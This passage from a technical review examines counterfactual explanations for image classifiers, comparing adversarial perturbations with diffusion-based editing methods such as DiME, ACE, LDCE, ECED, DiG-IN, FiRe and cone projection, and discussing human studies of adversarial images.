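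The perturbation shows the model's local sensitivity exactly, but it is misleading about what decides real cases. It moves each texture input by less than that input's ordinary spread, so none looks unusual alone, but it moves them all in the direction that raises the score. In real images, the texture inputs vary independently and their variations mostly cancel, so texture's total contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The perturbation shifts that total by 96 standard deviations, which would practically never happen without an attacker.

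The result depends heavily on the assumption that the texture inputs are independent. If every pair of them had a correlation of 0.1, texture would account for about 9% of the score's variance. If they all rose and fell together, it would account for half. The weights and the perturbation would be the same in all three cases, so an observer would need information about real images to tell which case applies.

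In this example, giving each texture input a clear name, as Browne and Swift would want, would not make the perturbation less misleading. Requiring the closest possible change wouldn't help either, because the calculation already finds it. That requirement excludes inputs with no effect, like gender in the loan example, but it doesn't separate necessary changes from unnecessary ones. Here the closest change has a length of 0.98 and alters shape as well as texture. Moving each texture input by 0.01 would flip the label without any change to shape, and that change would have a length of 1.00.

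A different distance function does help. If the search divides each change by that input's spread in the data, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, nearly all of the change goes into shape, which moves by 5, or one standard deviation. Browne and Swift may therefore have dismissed the distance function too quickly. However, this works because the example has a single input for shape. In a photograph, shape is a pattern across many pixels, each of which varies widely on its own, so scaling each pixel separately would not concentrate the change in shape. The distance function would have to reflect which combinations of pixel values occur in real images.

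Deep networks are not linear, but a common explanation of why attacks on them work is that small changes accumulate. Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers first blamed the non-linear parts of these networks. They later found that the networks can be too linear far from their training data, so that small differences add up through the layers. The numbers above are invented, however, and show only that sensitivity and reliance can differ. In some real classifiers the gap may be much smaller. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues lost most of its accuracy when fine detail was missing.

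### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner proposes that some of the patterns in a perturbation are artefacts. Researchers often treat these patterns as either real features of the data or random noise, but an artefact is neither. It arises when a method of processing interacts with the world, and it can be useful for prediction even though it isn't a feature of the thing observed. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is, but its shape and colour depend on the lens as much as on the light, and there is no flare in the scene itself.

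Buckner also gives an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route regularly gave him a visual migraine, with a jagged arc spreading across his field of vision. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so the arc perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

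He doesn't claim that adversarial patterns are all artefacts. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot, and those contrasts are real. A network might likewise detect real patterns that are invisible to people. He suggests three ways to tell the difference:

- Classify these patterns and find out which design choices in a network produce each kind.
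- Train networks of many different designs on the same data. A pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one design.
- Intervene on the pattern. Medication that removed the migraine arc would leave the forest as it was, which suggests that the arc was not part of the forest.

Buckner is mainly interested in whether scientists should trust such patterns, for instance when a network predicts how proteins fold. Explaining a classifier is a different task. When a network's labels for ordinary photographs depend on an artefact of its own processing, a counterfactual is honest if it shows that artefact, even though the artefact carries no information about zebras. Agreement between networks is also less useful for this task. It can show that a pattern comes from the data rather than from one network's design, but a developer may need to know about a quirk that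 only their own network has.

His third test is the most useful here, if the intervention is to remove the pattern from real photographs and see whether the classifier's labels change. In the linear example, removing texture would barely affect the labels. Elliott and colleagues suspect that the smallest perturbations exploit exploding gradients. This is also a claim about artefacts, and the same test would apply.

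### Can people read adversarial images?

Browne and Swift assume that changes to raw pixels mean nothing to people. Several psychologists and computer scientists have tested this assumption. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. The first used 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants saw each pattern with the network's label and a random one from the same set, and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

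The other experiments made the choice harder or used different images, such as coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people distinguish between an image looking like something and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A network has to output a label in either case, so its strange labels may reflect similarities that people can see too.

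Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the way these results were counted. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the network on only two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the network. They went back to the data and calculated how often the average participant chose the network's label:

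| Images and choice of labels | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
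| Photographs with a noisy patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but often only modestly. Some images accounted for much of the agreement. One pattern labeled "chainlink fence" looked like a chainlink fence, while agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 abstract patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, participants chose among four labels for each of ten abstract patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some visible property with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For instance, an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano could just as well be a lighter or a table lamp. The network assigned its label over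 99% confidence even though these alternatives were also among its classes. In another experiment, which used new static-like images, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

This reanalysis greatly weakens the claim that people can read such images. Participants seem to have used colour and rough form to rule out unlikely labels. Most of the images are also poor evidence about small perturbations, because the patterns and the static were not made by altering a photograph, and the changes to the digits and photographs were easy to see. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda picture that a network labels "gibbon" after a tiny change to every pixel. They attributed this to the limits of human eyesight rather than to a different way of recognising objects. Dujmović and colleagues answered that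 eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could match to their labels and others they could not.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) directly tested small perturbations of photographs in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their most informative experiment, 389 participants viewed two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, each copy perturbed toward a different wrong class. A participant might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. No colour value changed by more than 2 to 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

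People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy the networks favoured, and larger perturbations had more effect. Even at 2 levels the bias was statistically reliable, but participants followed the perturbation on only 52% of trials, whereas a network not used to make the perturbations followed it on 85.3%. The design rules out some simple explanations, such as a preference for the less distorted copy, because people's answers about the same two images differed depending on which class the question named.

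The finding shows that these perturbations carry some information for the human visual system, but not that people can interpret them. A person who picks the "cat" copy on 52 trials out of 100 cannot point to what makes it catlike, and participants made few errors when asked what a single perturbed picture showed. Veerabadran and colleagues also made their perturbations with groups of networks, which favours patterns that many networks share. In a further experiment, they compared two network designs. People responded more to perturbations from the design that relied somewhat more on shape, and those perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

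In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that combining networks had a far stronger effect. They suspected that a perturbation from one network contains recognisable features, but only in fragments obscured by noise. To recover them, they made ten copies of each photograph with slightly different random noise, attacked every copy with each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. The averages for 200 photographs often showed the outline of the object. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation and a list of 20 classes named the right class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

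They named the class of the original photograph, not the one the networks now predicted. These attacks only had to make the networks miss the correct label, and the averaged perturbation looked like a faint negative of the object, which reduces the object's contrast when added to the picture. A counterfactual should also show what the new class requires. Menn and colleagues found such changes between closely related classes. A Siamese cat changed toward "tiger" got stripes and more orange fur, and a hen changed toward "cock" got a larger, redder comb. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes differed between networks and tended to cancel out in the average.

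They also tested whether the recognisable part of the perturbation causes the errors. Four test networks correctly labelled 81.8% of the original photographs. Applying the averaged perturbation only inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. Applying it only to the background, which was the larger area, reduced accuracy to between 61% and 69%. This shows that changes to the object matter more than changes to its surroundings, but not that the visible outline is responsible, because they counted everything inside it as a recognisable feature, including fine texture that nobody could name.

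Averaging makes it harder to explain one particular classifier. In tests by Menn and colleagues, a network shown perturbations from another single network identified the original class about 5% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 38% to 56% for averaged perturbations. The average removes random noise, but also whatever is peculiar to any one of the 270 networks. A developer who wants to know why their own classifier confuses hens with cocks would see what many networks respond to, but would still have to check whether theirs relies on it.

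## The view that a generative filter is enough

One can clean the gradient of a single classifier with a diffusion model, rather than average over many networks as Menn and colleagues did. On this view, a standard classifier's gradient contains the changes that affect its prediction, mixed with patterns that never occur in photographs. A generator that has learned only what images look like can remove those patterns without adding information about the classes. The remaining change should be both understandable and honest, without retraining the classifier or adding a second one.

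### What a filter does to the gradient

The linear classifier with one shape input and 10,000 texture inputs shows why this could work. The smallest change that flipped its label drew 96% of its effect from texture, although shape accounted for nearly all the variation in its score on real images. Now put a filter in front of it. The filter adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every input, then replaces each noisy value with the best estimate of the original. For a normally distributed input with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the best estimate is the noisy value multiplied by

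$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+0.5^2}.$$

This factor is 0.99 for shape, where $s=5$, and 0.0004 for each texture input, where $s=0.01$. The filter therefore keeps almost all of a change to shape and almost none of a change to texture. An attack through the filter changes almost only shape, by about 5, or one standard deviation. The distance function that Wachter and colleagues recommended gave the same answer, but it needed a separate input for shape. A diffusion model learns which pixel values occur together, so in principle it can filter this way even when a shape covers many pixels.

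However, the result depends on the strength of the noise. Suppose every pair of texture inputs has a correlation of 0.1, so that texture accounts for about 9% of the variance of the score. Texture then supplies 68% of the change in the filtered image's score with noise of 0.5, but 2% with noise of 2. The weaker filter makes the classifier appear to rely on texture more than it does, the stronger one makes it appear to rely on texture less, and a viewer could not tell this from the pictures.

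A filter that removes faint detail does so even when the classifier depends on that detail. Jeanneret and colleagues want their filter to remove high-frequency information because ordinary attacks exploit it. But the CIFAR-10 network of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues apparently depended on fine detail. A counterfactual made for such a network through this filter would probably show some coarse change and leave out the fine detail.

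### Why a standard classifier steers badly

A diffusion model works on noisy pictures, which a standard classifier is not trained on. To measure the effect of this noise, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained two networks of the same design to detect the label "female" in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. One network learned from clean pictures and the other from pictures with the diffusion model's noise added. They call the second network "robust", but only in the sense of robust to random noise, since they did not train it on adversarial perturbations. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the diffusion model's 400 noise steps.

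They also measured how steady the gradient was. They made two versions of a picture at neighbouring noise levels, with the same pattern of noise in both, and computed

$$S_g=\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert},$$

where $f$ stands for the classifier's raw scores. A high value means that the gradient changes a lot when the picture barely changes. The values for the ordinary network were far higher than those for the noise-trained one. When the team used its raw gradients to guide a diffusion model, the process broke down and produced no usable images.

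Their repair has two parts. The first is to give the classifier the one-step estimate of the clean image, as Augustin and colleagues had done for counterfactuals. This brought back high accuracy on noisy pictures and made the gradient steadier, but not as steady as that of the noise-trained network. The second part is a moving average,

$$v_{\text{new}} = 0.99\,v_{\text{old}} + 0.01\,g,$$

where $g$ is the current gradient and $v$ is the direction that guides the diffusion model. Since $v$ starts at zero, guidance stays weak during the first steps, when the picture is almost pure noise.

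With both parts in place, the ordinary classifier could guide the generator. On artificial pictures of sports balls, guidance raised the share of generated images that counted as baseballs from 30% to 91%. On larger photographs of faces, the classifier labelled over 99% of the generated images "female", and faces that would otherwise have been male changed slightly.

Vaeth and colleagues generated these images from random noise rather than by editing a given photograph, so the experiments do not test counterfactuals directly. Steadiness is also a doubtful sign that a gradient is informative, because a gradient that did not depend on the image at all would be perfectly steady. Averaging keeps directions that persist across many noise levels, but the classifier may still rely little on them in ordinary photographs.

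*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) had already dealt with the noise, using more computation. Its method, DiME, was the first to make counterfactuals with a diffusion model. DiME adds noise to a photograph up to step 60 of 200 and then removes it gradually. At every step it runs the diffusion model all the way to a clean picture, gives that picture to the classifier, and uses the gradient to steer the next step. A second loss keeps the result similar to the original. If the label doesn't flip, DiME starts again with a stronger pull toward the target, trying up to three strengths. These retries partly explain its high flip rates.

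An exact gradient would have to pass back through all the denoising steps, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rearranged the formula for adding noise and used the approximation

$$\nabla_{z_t}L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t}L,$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy picture and $x_t$ the clean one made from it. In DiME, then, the diffusion model cleans the picture but not the gradient. The classifier's raw gradient goes into the noisy picture, and later denoising has to remove the unnatural parts.

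DiME's images looked much more realistic than those from earlier methods. Researchers often measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a separate network. Lower scores mean more realistic images. For edits that add or remove a smile on CelebA, DiME scored 3.17, and the best earlier method in the comparison scored 29.4.

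### Attacking through the filter

In their 2023 paper, Jeanneret and colleagues send the gradient back through the denoising as well. Their method, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE), works as follows on CelebA:

1. Add noise to the picture up to level 5 of 50.
2. Remove the noise in five steps with a diffusion model that has no access to class labels.
3. Give the cleaned picture to the classifier. Compute the loss toward the target label, plus a penalty for distance from the original.
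4. Trace the gradient back through the classifier and all five denoising steps, and change the picture by one step of PGD. Return to step 1, for 50 rounds in total, with no cap on the size of the change.
5. Compare the result with the original and make a mask that covers the largest differences and a margin around them.
6. Add noise to the result again and denoise it. At each step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original.

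The first four steps solve

$$\min_{x'}\;L\big(F(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x),$$

where $F$ is the filter made up of steps 1 and 2. This is the usual counterfactual objective with the filter placed in front of the classifier. The last two steps restore the original outside the mask, which removes side effects of the denoising such as a new hairstyle. The team chose the noise level so that filtering alone left a picture looking much the same and did not change its label. If it did, the filter could cause a flip without any help from the classifier's gradient.

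On CelebA, ACE flipped 99.9% of a smile classifier's labels and 99.4% of an age classifier's. The best FID for smiles was 1.27, and a face-recognition network matched 99.9% of the edited faces to the original person. The high flip rates may not hold in every implementation. *FiRe* lists a flip rate of 77.5% for the version of ACE that flipped 99.4% of age labels in the original paper, and does not explain the difference.

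ImageNet was harder for ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues tried three pairs of similar classes with a standard ResNet-50 classifier and noise up to level 5 of 25. Between zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), ACE flipped 47% of labels when the penalty was the sum of absolute changes and 81% when it was Euclidean distance. The researchers suggest that the classifier needs several features to decide, including the surroundings. Some zebras that became sorrels gained a stable-like background as well as a brown coat, while a few stripes were enough to turn a sorrel into a zebra.

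ACE also flipped over 99% of the labels when tested on a model that classifies street scenes as "forward" or "slow down", in some cases by painting traffic-light colours onto buildings. People can immediately recognise this change, and it suggests that the classifier responds to coloured spots even where no traffic light could be.

### Testing the edit without the filter

ACE attacks the classifier and the filter together, and their combined gradient can lead to edits that change the classifier's decision only when the filter is applied. Running the finished image through the classifier alone catches these edits, and the flip rates above count only edits that still change the decision without the filter.

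One experiment shows how much the edits depend on the filter's settings. ACE's attack skips most of the diffusion model's steps to save computation. Jeanneret and colleagues took the attacked pictures, before any repainting, and denoised them again without skipping steps. The flip rate fell from nearly 100% to about 93% for both smile and age. They had expected a drop, since the attack was made for the coarser steps. About one edit in fifteen therefore relied on a detail of the filter. The rest still flipped the classifier after denoising that the attack was not made for, which is evidence that they contain more than finely tuned noise.

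The bare-classifier test does not show which part of the finished change flipped the label. An edited mouth may contain both a visible smile and a faint pattern that passed through the filter, and the pattern might be the main cause of the flip. Or the diffusion model may have added visible features that don't affect the classifier's output.

A photograph of a real change avoids both problems because it contains no perturbation or generated pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many faces in their counterfactuals gained a frown when changed from "young" to "old". They photographed a person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the classifier's label changed from young to old. They had also noticed that edits toward "smiling" raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up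 on the cheeks increased its confidence.

These are the most direct tests of honesty in the paper, but they are very small. The frown test involved one person, and the paper gives no larger sample for the cheekbones. It also doesn't compare frowning with other expressions, such as raised eyebrows. The photographs show that the classifier can respond to a frown, but not how often frowns affect its age predictions.

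### Dropping parts of the gradient

In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) filter the gradient more directly. Their method, LDCE, works on a compressed version of the picture, a small grid of numbers that a decoder can turn back into an image. When they followed the classifier's gradient in this compressed space without a diffusion model, they got only invisible adversarial changes. Adding a diffusion model produced more meaningful changes, and they used a "consensus" rule to remove the remaining noise.

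The rule uses a generator that can take a class name or a text as input. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

so the difference between the generator's outputs with and without the class $c$ works as a classifier. This implicit classifier points in the direction that would make the picture more typical of $c$, which is also what the gradient of the target classifier is supposed to do. At each location $i$ of the compressed picture, LDCE compares the target classifier's gradient $g_i$ with the generator's direction $d_i$:

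$$g_i \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if the angle between } g_i \text{ and } d_i \text{ is at most } \gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The limit $\gamma$ was between 45° and 55°, which is fairly strict, though some noise will pass by chance. With four numbers per location, as in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, two unrelated directions lie within 50° of each other about 12% of the time.

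On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, LDCE flipped 98.4% of labels without the rule. With it, LDCE flipped 83.1% using a generator that takes class labels and 84.4% using one that takes text. The FID improved from 21.7 to 14.0 with class labels but only to 21.0 with text. For roughly 15% of the pictures, the flip depended on parts of the gradient that did not match the generator's direction. Some of these parts were probably adversarial noise, but others may have been features that the classifier uses and the generator doesn't associate with the class. For example, if a classifier recognised a dog breed by a breeder's watermark, the rule might delete the watermark from the explanation, and a developer would not learn that the classifier relied on it.

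The strongest evidence for LDCE comes from real images. Farid and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and made counterfactuals toward the correct class. A young bald eagle gained a white head, which suggested that the classifier fails on young birds because they don't have one yet. Other edits suggested that it confuses painted wooden spoons with maracas and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. They then collected 50 pictures of each kind from the internet. The classifier misclassified 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. When they retrained its last layer with half of these pictures, errors on the other half fell by 40%, 32% and 16%.

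This confirms that the classifier has trouble with these kinds of object. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because young eagles also differ from adults in the colour of their bodies and beaks. A direct test would change only the head.

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) select parts of the gradient by location instead. Their method, ECED, first uses Score-CAM to compute a heat map of the regions that support the original label. Regions above half of the map's maximum possible value become the foreground. ECED then repeatedly adds a little noise to the compressed picture, denoises it with Stable Diffusion, and computes the classifier's gradient. It sets this gradient to zero outside the foreground before changing the picture.

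Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient always lies within 90° of the full one, so a small enough step along it still lowers the loss. But the proof works for any region where the gradient isn't zero, including one chosen at random, so it is no evidence that the heat map selects the right region. The choice of region affects what the explanation can show. If a classifier recognises zebras by grassland, changing the background of a horse photograph might be enough to change the prediction to "zebra". But the heat map marks what supports "horse", which is probably the animal, so ECED would have to alter the animal even if the background mattered more.

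The following flip rates are for standard ResNet-50 classifiers on the three ImageNet pairs:

| Method | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, sum of absolute changes | 47% | 77% | 85% |
| ACE, Euclidean distance | 81% | 95% | 97% |
| LDCE, class labels | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| LDCE, text | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| ECED | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

### Where the class information comes from

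The generators in LDCE and ECED receive the name of the target class, and the one in ACE does not. This may help explain the higher flip rates in the table, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. A generator given the word "zebra" can draw stripes because it has learned that zebras have them. The label may then flip even if the classifier ignores stripes, as long as the generator also adds something the classifier uses.

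LDCE uses the class name only to choose which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep, and it denoises without the name. ECED denoises with a prompt that includes the name, such as "A photo of a zebra". Each round covers only 5 of 50 noise levels and starts from a picture that only the classifier's gradient has altered, so the prompt's additions do not build up across rounds. But the gradient passes back through the prompted denoising, so the prompt can still shape its direction. Luu and colleagues do not report a run with the class left out of the prompt, which would be the simplest way to measure this influence. For faces, they also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "smiling" and "old", the same labels that their classifiers predict.

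Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, rely on the class name most heavily. Besides the target classifier, their method uses Stable Diffusion, a model that writes captions and another that outlines objects. It runs in four stages:

1. Write a caption for the photograph, and find the starting noise and settings with which Stable Diffusion reproduces it.
2. Replace the class name in the caption, for example by changing "dog" to "cat". Reuse Stable Diffusion's internal maps of which word affects which region, to preserve the layout.
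3. Outline the main object, so that changes to the background cost more than changes to the object.
4. Adjust the starting noise and the encoded text by gradient steps, to raise the classifier's probability for the target class and keep the background as it was.

Augustin and colleagues note that the classifier often assigns a low probability of the target class to images generated from the new caption, since it is not used in the first two stages. The gradient in the last stage therefore does affect the result. But the picture may already contain a cat before the gradient is applied, without any influence from the classifier. A developer who sees only the finished image cannot tell which of the cat's features came from the caption and which came from the gradient.

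In a user study, people preferred these counterfactuals to those from the group's earlier method in 59.5% of cases and preferred the earlier ones in 18.1%. They rated 76% of the new images as realistic, compared with 40% of the old, and found meaningful features of the target class in 81% of the new images, compared with 64% of the old. These questions all measure how legible the images are to people. A well-drawn basketball would score well on each of them even if the classifier recognised basketballs by the floor of the court.

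The method can still suggest useful hypotheses. A version of CLIP that classifies images by comparing them with class names mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's viaducts as steel arch bridges. Counterfactuals toward "viaduct" changed the shape of the arches, so Augustin and colleagues concluded that the model separates the classes by arch shape. They had also retrieved real photographs of arch bridges from a large image collection, and the model confidently labelled stone bridges among them "steel arch bridge". These photographs confirm the error but don't establish that arch shape causes it, because the words "arch bridge" also appear in the wrong label. Augustin and colleagues themselves suspect that the class names cause the error.

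Earlier researchers had identified neurons in an ImageNet classifier that seemed to respond to backgrounds. In another experiment, the group kept the object fixed and changed the background to reduce the activity of one such neuron. This removed the sand around a fiddler crab, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 93% to 4%. Doing the same for another neuron removed the dry grass around a prairie chicken, and confidence fell from 87% to 1%. The group's ordinary counterfactuals penalise changes to the background, so they would tend to miss both dependencies.

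DiME, ACE and *FiRe* use generators that receive no class name, so only the classifier can push the image toward the target. This removes the most obvious source of outside information, but a generator trained on faces also learns which features go together. When Jeanneret and colleagues denoised their attacked pictures again, about as many facial attributes changed as before, but they changed together in ways that fitted the data much better. They took this as a sign that the diffusion model had captured the links between attributes. If the classifier's gradient starts a smile at the mouth, the diffusion model may raise the cheeks simply because smiling people have raised cheeks.

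The photograph of the person with high cheekbones is more informative than the edited faces that prompted it, because the diffusion model could have added high cheekbones to those faces on its own. The model played no part in the photograph, and the classifier still labeled it "smiling".

### Editing at a single noise level

*FiRe*, published in August 2026, is an attempt to do without class names. Besides the classifier, it uses a generator trained separately on each dataset and a perceptual loss that discourages other changes to the picture. It mixes the photograph with noise once, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and edits this noisy version up to 15 times, instead of moving from high noise to low. In each round, the generator turns the noisy version into a clean picture in a single step. The classifier's gradient for the clean picture then passes back through the generator and changes the noisy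 version.

The classifier also determines which region to edit. The method averages the classifier's gradient over 20 slightly noisy copies of the picture and keeps the pixels where this average is largest, such as the top 5% for smiles and 12% for age. Areas edited in one round stay editable in later rounds. The method stops once the classifier gives the target label a probability of 85%, since further edits might add changes that aren't needed to flip the label.

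*FiRe* flipped all labels on CelebA and 99.9% on a version with larger pictures, with FIDs of 0.69 to 3.02. It made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as the best earlier method. On chest X-rays, it flipped every label in a task that required removing a pacemaker. Repeating the guidance and using a mask contributed a great deal to this performance. For smiles on the larger pictures, a single round of guidance flipped only 41.6% of labels. Repeated rounds without a mask flipped 95.2%, but their FID was 19.1, compared with 1.98 for the full method.

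No helper model chooses the region in this method, but the generator still fills it. How freely it can do so depends on the share of noise, which the paper varied for smiles:

| Share of noise | Flip rate | Average number of other facial attributes changed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.3% | 3.16 | 5.37 |
| 40% | 99.9% | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.78 | 8.14 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 12.6 |

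The paper uses 40%, which is best on all these measures, but none of them measures what the classifier relies on. In the linear example, texture supplied 68% or 2% of the change in the score depending on the amount of noise, when the right figure was 9%. If a real classifier depends on a faint texture, the setting that produces the most natural-looking faces could remove it. Testing this would require a classifier whose dependence on some feature is already known.

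## The view that a second classifier is needed

A generative filter can only pass on what the classifier's gradient contains. When Augustin and colleagues guided a diffusion model with a standard Swin transformer, a modern type of image classifier, the pictures hardly changed. Giving the classifier the one-step estimate of the clean picture didn't solve the problem. In one example meant to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the Swin transformer gave the result a 99% probability of being a weevil, but the picture showed no meaningful change. The team concluded that a standard classifier's gradient is too noisy to guide the diffusion model alone, and that a robust classifier has to help set the direction of the guidance.

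Members of the same group had earlier avoided the problem by explaining only robust classifiers. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, attacked such classifiers directly, without a generator, so the visible changes came only from the classifier being explained. But their robust network labelled 57.5% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 76.0% for a standard network of the same design. Augustin and colleagues therefore used the robust network to help explain more accurate classifiers.

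Despite their result with the Swin transformer, a standard classifier can sometimes guide a visible edit. ACE and *FiRe* both did this by passing the gradient back through the generator many times. The kind of edit also matters. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) tested standard and robust classifiers that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that causes lesions on the retina. With the standard classifier as the guide, the diffusion model added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy eyes, but it did remove lesions from diseased ones. According to the journal version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, it removed them about as well as with a robust classifier. A possible reason is that the diffusion model can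 fill a small area with ordinary retina by itself, but needs a gradient that specifies what a lesion looks like to add one.

### Cone projection

Augustin and colleagues combine the two classifiers by a method called cone projection. The diffusion process starts from a half-noised version of the photograph, at step 100 of 200. At every denoising step, the method does the following:

1. Make the one-step estimate of the clean picture and give it to both classifiers.
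2. Compute each classifier's gradient for the target class and scale it to length 1. Call the result $v$ for the classifier under study and $w$ for the robust helper.
3. If the angle between $v$ and $w$ is at most 30°, use $w$ as it is.
4. If the angle is larger, turn $w$ toward $v$ until the two are 30° apart.

All directions within 30° of $v$ form a cone around it, which gives the method its name. To carry out the turn, the method first takes the part of $w$ that is at right angles to $v$ and scales it to length 1:

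$$r=\frac{w-(w\cdot v)\,v}{\lVert w-(w\cdot v)\,v\rVert},\qquad u=\cos 30^\circ\,v+\sin 30^\circ\,r .$$

The strict projection of $w$ is $(u\cdot w)\,u$, but the method rescales it to length 1, so normally only the direction $u$ matters. The new mean of the denoising step is

$$\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\lVert\mu_\theta\rVert\left[\,0.1\,u-0.15\,\frac{\nabla d}{\lVert\nabla d\rVert}\right],$$

where $d$ is the sum of absolute differences from the original photograph. Scaling both gradients to a fixed length allowed the team to use the same settings for all images and classifiers.

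To a first approximation, a small step along $u$ raises the target classifier's score 87% as much as a step of the same length along the classifier's own gradient, because $u\cdot v=\cos 30^\circ\approx 0.87$. If the method uses $w$ unchanged, the angle is at most 30°, so the figure is at least 87%.

The paper says that the projected gradient always raises the score, but if the two gradients are more than 120° apart, $u\cdot w$ is negative and the step lowers it. This should be rare, since unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The guarantee also covers only the classifier's part of the update. The term that pulls the image back toward the original photograph has a larger weight, 0.15 compared with 0.1, and can cancel the gain.

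### How much comes from the helper

If the two gradients are at right angles, then $r=w$ and the step is $0.87\,v+0.5\,w$. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so a quarter of the step's squared length comes from the helper. The share depends on the width of the cone. Augustin and colleagues varied the width from 1° to 50°, with a standard ConvNeXt classifier as the target, and looked for features of the target class in the pictures:

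| Width of the cone | Weight of the target's gradient | Weight of the helper's gradient | Helper's share of squared length | Class features in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 7% | Often missing |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 25% | In all images |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | 59% | In all images |

They chose 30° because it made the changes visible while staying fairly close to the target's gradient. But the pattern in the table makes it harder to credit the target with what appears. At 15°, the target accounts for 93% of the squared length, yet the pictures often show nothing recognisable. Recognisable features appear reliably only when the helper's share grows.

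The shares assume that the two gradients are at right angles, and measurements suggest this is a reasonable approximation. Farid and colleagues recorded the angle while the method generated counterfactuals for 100 images, at 100 steps each. It was above 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the method turned the helper's gradient at almost every step. At 60°, the step is $0.58\,v+0.58\,w$, halfway between the two gradients, and at larger angles the target's gradient has the greater weight. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) also describes the gradients of standard classifiers as largely orthogonal to those of other models.

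Luu and colleagues write that when the gradients differ greatly, the counterfactual comes primarily from the robust model. This is wrong if it refers to the step, since the target supplies three quarters of the step's squared length. It may still be right about the finished picture, because the diffusion model removes patterns that look like noise, and the target's gradient consists largely of such patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that denoising keeps a tenth of the target's part and all of the robust model's. The weights 0.87 and 0.5 then become 0.087 and 0.5, and the robust model accounts for 97% of the squared length of what remains.

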